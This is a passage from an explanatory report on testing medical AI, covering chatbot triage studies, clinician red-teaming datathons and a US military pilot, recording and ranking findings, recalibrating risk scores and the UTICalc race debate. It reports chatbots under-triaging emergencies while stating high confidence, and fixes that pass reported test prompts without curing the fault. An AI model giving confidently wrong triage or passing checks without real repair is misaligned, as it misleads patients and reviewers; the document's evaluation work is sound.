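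Adding the nudging remark raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3% among borderline cases, where two adjacent levels were acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, but the results for under-triage were too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

Mount Sinai also reported that the chatbot's suicide-crisis alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the tables suggest they were closer to erratic. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the patient had identified a method, and in 25 of 128 when the patient hadn't. In one high-risk case, it appeared every time without laboratory results and never when the prompt included them. A safeguard that depends on irrelevant laboratory results is alarming even if the alerts weren't inverted, and a clinician could check for this by hand in a few minutes.

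The answer format also mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 original descriptions to six LLMs other than ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. They also had an LLM rewrite the descriptions as messages a patient might send, and let the models answer either with a letter or in their own words.

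| Prompt and answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage in the last column told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the markers put these answers in the lower one, which makes free text seem far more dangerous. A separate experiment with a different description of asthma found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could use its own words.

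Reviewers can't use a chatbot's stated confidence to tell which answers to check. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots with 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time.

### Who should do which part

It makes sense for people to propose realistic failures and for machines to test them at scale. The chatbot tests already work partly this way. Clinicians wrote the scenarios for the ChatGPT Health study and the 690-scenario test, and 262 physicians developed HealthBench. The programs mostly added repetition and variation.

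The cases lack variety, and a datathon could help most with that. Sixteen versions of an asthma attack cover only one kind of emergency. If ten tables of clinicians each wrote six emergencies from their own experience, in words that patients had used, the organisers would have up to 60 different emergencies instead of two. A program could run each one 20 times in each of two answer formats overnight, producing up to 2,400 answers.

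People also have to check what the machines produce. A physician reviewed 60 patient-style messages that an LLM had written for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, and found that eight had changed the urgency or content of the case. The researchers replaced them. Otherwise, some correct answers to the altered messages would have been counted as errors. Clinicians should read a random sample of the automated grader's marks as well as the ones it flags.

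A prepared test can sometimes be run by hand. Five members of the Mount Sinai team collected the ChatGPT Health answers through the ordinary website on 9–11 January, according to the tables. This is about what one datathon team could do over a long weekend. The slow part is writing good cases and agreeing on the right answers, which organisers can do before the event.

For risk scores, the division is less clear. A program can calculate observed-to-expected ratios for hundreds of subgroups in seconds, so participants add little by calculating them by hand. They are more useful for suggesting groups that nobody thought to record, or for explaining why a score fails, as with the lost lactate results in the invented example. The Pittsburgh teams, which raised concerns but found no clear bias, might have made more progress if they had started with a computed table of ratios and confidence intervals.

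This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a study comparing the failures that a datathon, a longer challenge and an automated test find in the same model. The Stanford event's 20.1% rate of inappropriate answers and the automated attackers' 94% come from different models, prompts and definitions of failure, so the gap doesn't show that machines are better at finding failures.

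A fair comparison would test the same chatbot with a group of people and with a program, allowing each the same number of clinician hours, including time spent checking results. A separate panel would then rerun every reported failure and judge whether it matters, without knowing who found it. Suppose the people find 20 confirmed failures, the program finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. If the two searches were independent and every failure was equally easy to find, there would be about 60 failures in total (20 × 30/10), and the two methods together would have found 40 of them.

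That estimate would be too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious failures, and too high if each finds kinds that the other misses. Comparing the two lists would be more useful than estimating the total. If the program had found nearly everything that people found, a hospital would not need to ask its clinicians to give up a weekend. The event's contribution would be any dangerous failures that the program had missed.

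## How findings reach the people who build and deploy models

Finding a dangerous failure at a datathon helps patients only if someone who can change the model, or stop using it, acts on the finding. For that to happen, the team must record the finding after the event, clinicians outside the team must review it, and another group must repeat the test. The hospital or developer then ranks the finding against other problems and chooses a remedy. Finally, it tests the changed model on cases that weren't used to design the remedy, and adds the failure to a permanent test set for later versions.

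Published accounts of the events in Pittsburgh, Atlanta, Stanford and Toronto don't report that any hospital or developer changed a clinical model as a result. Some may have done so without announcing it, since a hospital gains little by publicizing that its risk score was wrong. Most of the evidence on how findings lead to fixes comes from models that researchers examined outside datathons.

### What the record has to contain

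The person who receives a finding probably wasn't at the datathon and may have a reason to doubt it, so the finding has to be recorded in enough detail for them to repeat the test.

| What to record | For a risk score | For a chatbot | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The software release, the weights and the rule for filling in missing values | The exact model, the date, the settings and any standing instructions | The developer says the current version is different, and nobody can tell whether it is |
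| Data or prompt | The dates of the stays, the patients left out and the code | The exact wording, with any earlier messages | Someone repeats the test on slightly different material and gets a different result |
| Output | Observed and predicted deaths, in the group and in everyone else | The whole answer | Reviewers have to trust the team's summary of it |
| Clinical reference | The outcome that counts, and the size of gap that would matter | The guideline or the clinicians' written judgement | The developer replies that the output is acceptable |
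| Repeats | The number of subgroups examined, and the result in held-back records | The number of runs and of failures | Nobody can tell a regular failure from an accident |

A developer who tries a prompt once may see nothing wrong and close the case. If the record shows that the chatbot failed in 6 of 20 runs, the developer knows to try the prompt at least ten times.

The form MIT Critical Data gives to LLM-athon groups leaves out the model's version, the exact prompt, and the number of runs, so a developer would have trouble using the result.

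A team usually can't send patients' records with its report, so the code is especially important for a risk score. The developer can use it to run the same comparison on another hospital's patients.

Who should see the record, and when, is less clear. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) notes that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong incentives not to share what they find, and that researchers had no shared norms for releasing such findings. Organisers could settle this in the participants' agreement, for example by having the team send the record to the hospital and the developer at once, then publish it after 90 days with or without a reply.

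### Deciding which findings matter

Two clinicians from outside the team should read the record separately and say whether the output is wrong and what would probably happen to the patient. Their review can settle a case quickly. For example, if a score underestimates deaths among transferred patients, a clinician may know that the hospital takes in many dying patients for palliative care. The gap would still be real, but the remedy might be to exclude those patients from the score.

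Someone has to retest reported failures, because about a quarter of those from Toronto didn't recur on the same model a few months later.

The hospital can rank the surviving findings by severity, meaning how badly a failure could hurt a patient, and use reach, meaning how many patients it affects, to order failures that are about equally severe. For example, a chatbot might invent harmless personal details in 3,000 notes a year, draft 240 messages that wrongly tell patients to stop a medicine, and give a lethal dose for a drug that the hospital prescribes five times a year. Staff catch nine out of ten of the messages, so 24 reach patients. The hospital should fix the lethal dose first, then the messages, then the invented details. Multiplying severity by reach is less safe because it could put the invented details first.

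The number of participants who reported a failure is a poor measure of how widespread it is. Participants at ten tables may have found the same failure because the organisers gave them all the same example.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence that the remedy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for a group are too high or too low by a similar amount | Recalibrate | The score ranks the group's patients well |
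| An input is faulty, or stands in for something else | Change the input | The error disappears among patients for whom the input is sound |
| The training data had too few patients of this kind | Collect data | Performance keeps improving as the model trains on more of their records |
| The probabilities are right, but staff act at the wrong level of risk | Alter the threshold | Clinicians accept the new balance of missed cases and needless treatment |
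| The model fails only for some patients or tasks | Restrict its use | Staff can easily recognise the exceptions |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, or nobody can repair it safely | Withdraw it | Staff manage at least as well without it |

A hospital that buys a chatbot usually can't retrain it, but it can change the standing instructions that go with every prompt, block some requests, or have staff approve each answer.

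Recalibration is the cheapest repair for a risk score. In the earlier example with 5,000 transferred patients, 8% died and the score predicted 6.5%. A logistic regression adds up its terms as log-odds, so the correction belongs on that scale:

log(0.08/0.92) − log(0.065/0.935) = −2.442 − (−2.666) = 0.224

Adding 0.22 to a transferred patient's total multiplies the odds of death by about 1.25. A predicted risk of 5% becomes 6.2%, and one of 20% becomes 23.8%. The order of the transferred patients doesn't change, so the AUROC among them stays the same.

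The figure of 0.22 is exact only if all the transferred patients have the same predicted risk. If a tenth of them had a 35% risk and the rest about 3.3%, the shift would need to be about 0.27. Software can find the right value by re-estimating the constant b₀ for these patients while keeping the other weights fixed. The number of deaths also limits precision. With 400, the 95% interval for the simple calculation runs from about 0.12 to 0.33.

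The hospital has to add 0.22 to the totals of transferred patients only. If it added 0.22 for everyone, predicted deaths among the other 45,000 patients would rise from 3,000 to about 3,700, assuming they all had the average risk, although only 2,970 died. The formula therefore needs a new input for whether a patient came from another hospital, which adds 0.22 if they did and 0 if they didn't.

Few people would object to that correction, but more might if the group were an ethnic one. The correction would then improve calibration for the group but reduce individual fairness, because two patients with identical measurements would get different predictions.

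A shift can also hide the cause of an error. If the score is too low because lactate results get lost between hospitals, 0.22 is an average over patients with and without lost results. Once someone repairs the data link, the score will predict too many deaths among transferred patients unless the hospital also removes the shift.

### A urinary-infection calculator without race

UTICalc's developers had to decide whether to include a child's demographic group as an input. The calculator, from the University of Pittsburgh, estimates the chance that a feverish child aged 2 to 23 months has a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't provide a urine sample on request, so doctors who need one quickly have to use a catheter. This is uncomfortable, but missing an infection can lead to kidney scarring.

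*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the calculator changed. The 2018 version used five yes-or-no facts: whether the child was under a year old, was a circumcised boy, was Black, had a temperature above 39°C, and had another likely source of fever. It recommended a catheter if the risk of a urinary infection was 2% or higher. In 2020 the developers tried removing race. This narrowed the gap between Black and other children in the share of infections caught, but hardly changed the total number diagnosed. They kept race in the formula and added an alert for cases where it had decided the recommendation. In 2022 they replaced race with two other facts, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours.

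Race did help to predict infection. *Reassessment of the Role of Race* (2022) pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of infection were 2.44 times as high among non-Black children as among Black children. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the ratio was 4.84, so flawed research probably doesn't explain the difference. If a calculator gave a non-Black child a 3% risk, dividing the odds by 2.44 would give a Black child with the same symptoms a risk of about 1.3%. Only the non-Black child would then get a catheter.

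The 2022 version was about as accurate overall as the 2018 version, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 35% in the training data, but it recommended catheters for different children. Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions in 292 cases.

| Change in recommendation | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| From no catheter to catheter | 27 | 8 |
| From catheter to no catheter | 7 | 35 |
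| No change | 78 | 137 |

The net change would be 20 more catheters among the 112 Black children and 27 fewer among the other 180. The developers had foreseen something similar. Smith, who summarised the 2022 paper for the website JournalFeed, quotes their estimate of "an 18% increase in testing of Black children", with no increase in the number of infections found.

Critics of using race argue that it is a bad stand-in for biology. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* argues that a 2011 American guideline, by counting race as a risk factor, implied that some children's urinary tracts resist bacteria better because of their race, which current evidence doesn't support. Smith asks what a doctor should enter for a child with one Black parent. *Applying Quality Improvement Methodology to Standardize Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* reports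 that a team at one health system dropped race from the guideline's risk factors in its own rules.

The argument for keeping race is that removing it exposes more Black children to catheterization, which is uncomfortable and will usually find no infection. Which version is fairer depends on whether missed infections or unnecessary catheterizations matter more, and the two versions may differ little in overall effect. When Anderson and colleagues combined the predictions with the downsides of testing, treatment and missed infections, the versions scored 0.9504 and 0.9499 on a scale of expected benefit.

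The gap in expected benefit between Black and other children shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068. The paper treats this as possibly due to chance (P = 0.44), but the change is about three times its reported standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with that P value. The benefit scale is also based on what an insurer or patient would pay, so it may give too little weight to a child's discomfort. Shaikh, one of the paper's authors, also helped develop UTICalc.

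In *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026) tested the version without race on 2,561 new patients, 111 of whom had an infection, at two Canadian hospitals. Their results also show the effect of changing a threshold.

| Who decides on a urine test | Children tested | Infections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as they normally would | 1,157 | 2 |
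| UTICalc, at a risk of 2% | 1,719 | 4 |
| UTICalc, at a risk of 5% | 731 | 20 |

Doctors at these specialist hospitals did better than the calculator at 2%, so UTICalc may be more useful where staff see fewer children. The study doesn't report results by race, so it doesn't show whether the new version is better for Black children.

It also contains a mistake that could lead to the wrong fix. The ratio of observed to expected infections was 0.84, so the calculator predicted too many (about 132, when 111 occurred), but the term used in the text is "underprediction". A hospital that relied on the text would raise the predictions when it should lower them by about 0.18 on the log-odds scale. A record that gives both counts prevents this confusion.

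UTICalc's developers needed neither a datathon to prompt them nor a vendor's permission, but six years still passed between their first attempt to remove race and the publication of a test on new patients. The current online version is the University of Pittsburgh's *UTICalc Version 3.0*.

### The US military's 800 findings

Over 200 people took part in the US military's red-teaming pilot in autumn 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals. They included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. Participants compared three popular LLMs on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The exercise produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

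The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ran the pilot with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* reports that participants volunteered and were told to simulate realistic situations with fictional patients. The organisers hid the names of the LLMs to prevent bias. A spokesperson said some findings concerned demographic bias, but gave almost no other details.

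Hiding the names of the three products during the test was sensible, because people may judge a product they already use more leniently. But the names stayed hidden afterwards, so a hospital elsewhere can't tell whether it uses one of them.

The count of 800 findings is also very weak evidence of how safe the models were. If 200 participants each tried 20 prompts, the models failed on about 20% of them, but if each tried 200, the rate was about 2%. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, how the findings divide between the models, or how many findings describe the same failure. They also don't separate dangerous advice from clumsy summaries, although a model with 50 trivial findings may be safer than one with two that could kill a patient.

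This event had a better plan for using its findings than most. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* quotes a press release that promised benchmark datasets for evaluating "future vendors and tools". The findings were also meant to shape the department's policies, and CDAO told DefenseScoop that it was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run such exercises.

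Nearly two years after the pilot, neither the datasets nor the playbook appears to be public, though the department may be using them internally. No vendor appears to have announced a change in response to the pilot. The closest public document is a toolkit that CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* announced in December 2024. It helps project leaders assess generative AI, but it implements a separate memo and isn't the promised set of medical test cases. The Federation of American Scientists' undated policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the department establish a benchmark repository.

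Military hospitals have started using AI to write notes. DVIDS's *Leveraging technology to support all warfighters through ambient listening* describes a late 2025 trial that offered about 400 clinicians at four hospitals a tool that records appointments and drafts the notes. DVIDS's *Defense Health Network Central rolls out ambient listening technology* (2026) reports that the wider rollout began in February 2026 and that feedback has been enthusiastic. Patients liked the eye contact, and a psychiatrist said that notes that used to take him 30 to 45 minutes now take five to ten.

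This kind of feedback is weak evidence of accuracy. A busy doctor can easily miss a plausible invented detail like the ones ChatGPT added to notes at Stanford. Clinicians must review and sign each draft, so the agency could compare drafts with signed notes and count the corrections. The 2024 findings on note summaries would also have helped test the tool, but the agency doesn't seem to have said whether it used them.

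### Public reports and community audits

The Pittsburgh organisers published much more than the military did. They put the opening talks, the instructions and all five teams' submissions on Zenodo, a public archive, where anyone can examine how a team reached its conclusions. Hochheiser and colleagues' paper has three of GOSSIS-1's developers as co-authors, so the concerns also reached people who could change the score. The paper reports no change to GOSSIS-1, which is reasonable, since no team had found clear bias and access to developers doesn't help much unless the findings are specific enough to act on.

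MIT Critical Data's 2026 programme includes an hour of auditing deployed AI tools, called Health AI Systems Thinking for Community (HASTC). People with clinical, technical, policy and community backgrounds look for bias, unequal effects and hidden assumptions, and their recommendations are meant to go to the institutions that use the tools. The principle behind HASTC is that the people most affected by an algorithm should lead its evaluation. In *Health AI Systems Thinking for Equity Workshop*, Walker (2024) describes a workshop with a nearly identical name, held in Toronto in October 2024, where she was a mentor and Celi was one of the hosts.

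Patients and community members can raise problems that a table of predictions leaves out, such as whether people know a model is involved in their care. But the programme describes the audit only briefly and doesn't name the tools, the institutions or the recipients of the recommendations. A hospital can easily ignore advice it didn't ask for, so before the event, organisers should get it to nominate a recipient and promise a written reply.

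In another workshop on the same day, groups name a use for which a health AI tool shouldn't be deployed unless it has a particular ability. Audit groups could put their advice in the same form, such as "The hospital shouldn't use this chatbot for discharge instructions if it can't produce them in Spanish as accurately as in English." A manager can test whether the chatbot meets that requirement and restrict its use if it doesn't.

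### Passing the test without curing the fault

A developer who receives ten prompts that a model failed can make it pass all ten without fixing the underlying fault. For example, if a chatbot tells patients to stop taking a heart medicine immediately, a filter that blocks the words "stop taking it" would prevent every recorded failure, but the chatbot could still tell the next patient to skip the tablets until Monday.

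Some evidence suggests that models depend on familiar forms of a question. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same medical reasoning as before, but accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. The models may have memorised the original questions, or they may just be reluctant to choose such an answer.

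The team can test whether a fix works beyond the reported cases by keeping some cases secret. Suppose it has 40 prompts about stopping medicines, and the chatbot fails on 12 of the first 20 and 12 of the other 20. The team sends the developer only the first 20. If the new version fails on one of those and nine of the secret prompts, the fix mostly applies to the prompts the developer saw. If it fails on one of those and only two of the secret prompts, the fault itself has probably become much rarer.

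The secret prompts gradually become less useful, because a developer who keeps adjusting the model until its score improves is indirectly fitting it to them. A permanent test set therefore needs both old failures and new cases. The old failures show whether an update has brought them back. This is a real risk, because GPT-4o and other newer versions failed on some Stanford prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered well. New cases, which further datathons could supply, replace the ones that developers have seen.

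Risk scores have the same problem. Recalibrating a score makes the ratio of observed to expected deaths exactly 1 among the patients used to recalibrate it, even if the original gap was due to chance. The hospital has to check the new version on later patients. It should also check whether the change made predictions worse for everyone else.

### When the fault lies outside the model

Celi has a more fundamental objection. UCSF's *AI Seminar Series* announced his talk "The Model Is Not the Problem" for 11 September 2026. He argues that stricter evaluation of models before release, which is health systems' usual response to doubts about AI, isn't enough, because the data reflect the care that produced them and most institutions can't do the analysis needed to find the cause of an error. Risks also grow unpredictably when several AI tools interact with one another and with staff. He concludes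 that hospitals need to evaluate the whole system around a model, and that no organisation can do this alone.

Pulse oximeters support his argument. If a device reads too high in patients with darker skin, a developer could add a correction to the risk score, and its predictions might become accurate on average. But a nurse would still see a falsely reassuring reading and might not give oxygen, so the patient needs a better device. Celi told Borfitz that reports of this problem go back to the 1970s. He also criticised a 2013 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policy that considered a study diverse enough if 15% of participants were people of colour. The FDA's newer draft guidance requires 25% of participants to have the darkest skin, which he still considers insufficient.

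Celi's argument is weaker as a reason to leave models alone. The score that predicted patients' costs instead of their illnesses reflected unequal care, but changing what it predicted removed most of the measured bias. Hospitals can recalibrate a score within a month, while the redistribution of power that Celi wants could take decades. The two efforts don't conflict as long as the people who correct the model also report what caused the bias.

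If causes are as hard to find as Celi says, a datathon team will rarely establish whether a gap comes from the model, the records or the care. The team should report which causes it has ruled out and refer the rest to someone who can investigate them. That would be the hospital's IT department for lost lactate results and the maternity ward for rounded birthweights.

### Who has to act

Participants go home after the event, and organisers rarely have authority over a model. Someone at the hospital that uses the model therefore needs to be responsible for follow-up, with time for the work and access to the developer. The developer may have to make the repair, but it is a poor choice for this role because it would be judging complaints about its own product and may not know how staff use the model.

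The hospital first has to know which models it uses. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public hospital system, publishes an inventory of its AI. Oliverio (2026), in *VA uses hundreds of AI systems*, reports that the latest inventory marks 215 uses as high-impact, though veterans may not know when a system is involved in their care. The Defense Health Agency reports that a similar count for military medicine found over 120 active projects in January 2024. These inventories would be more useful to a datathon team if each entry named the model's version and a person who receives reports of failures.

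Regulators in the United States have asked for little evidence that AI devices improve patients' health. Borfitz reports an analysis by Celi's group which found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been tested for this. More than 90% reached the market through a route called 510(k), where a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That older device may have been cleared in the same way. The group traced one recent approval back to a product that was already on sale when the modern rules began in 1976.

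Celi's group proposes that developers register every evaluation of patient-facing AI in advance, with a public protocol, and produce evidence in three stages. Before clearance, they would test the device on past records from diverse patients. Around the time of clearance, they would study at least 500 patients prospectively. Afterwards, they would run trials at several hospitals with at least 2,000 patients and analyse subgroups chosen in advance. Celi told Borfitz that the group offered these details reluctantly, because the journal required concrete recommendations, and meant them to provoke better ideas.

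The proposal would be a large improvement, but the trials would be too small to find many subgroup failures. If 8% of patients die, a trial of 2,000 would include 160 deaths in total, fewer than the 180 needed in a single subgroup for a good chance of detecting a ratio of 1.23. Regulators would also have to require monitoring after release, as Celi wants. They could make developers accept outside findings, answer them within a fixed time and publish what they changed.

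Hospitals can write similar terms into a purchase contract without waiting for new rules. The vendor would have to announce each new version, let the hospital store every prediction, and allow outside teams to test the model and publish the results. It would also have to keep the previous version available in case an update made things worse. The contract should set a deadline for responding to a serious finding. If the deadline passes without a remedy, the owner at the hospital should be able to suspend the model for the affected patients without the vendor's consent.
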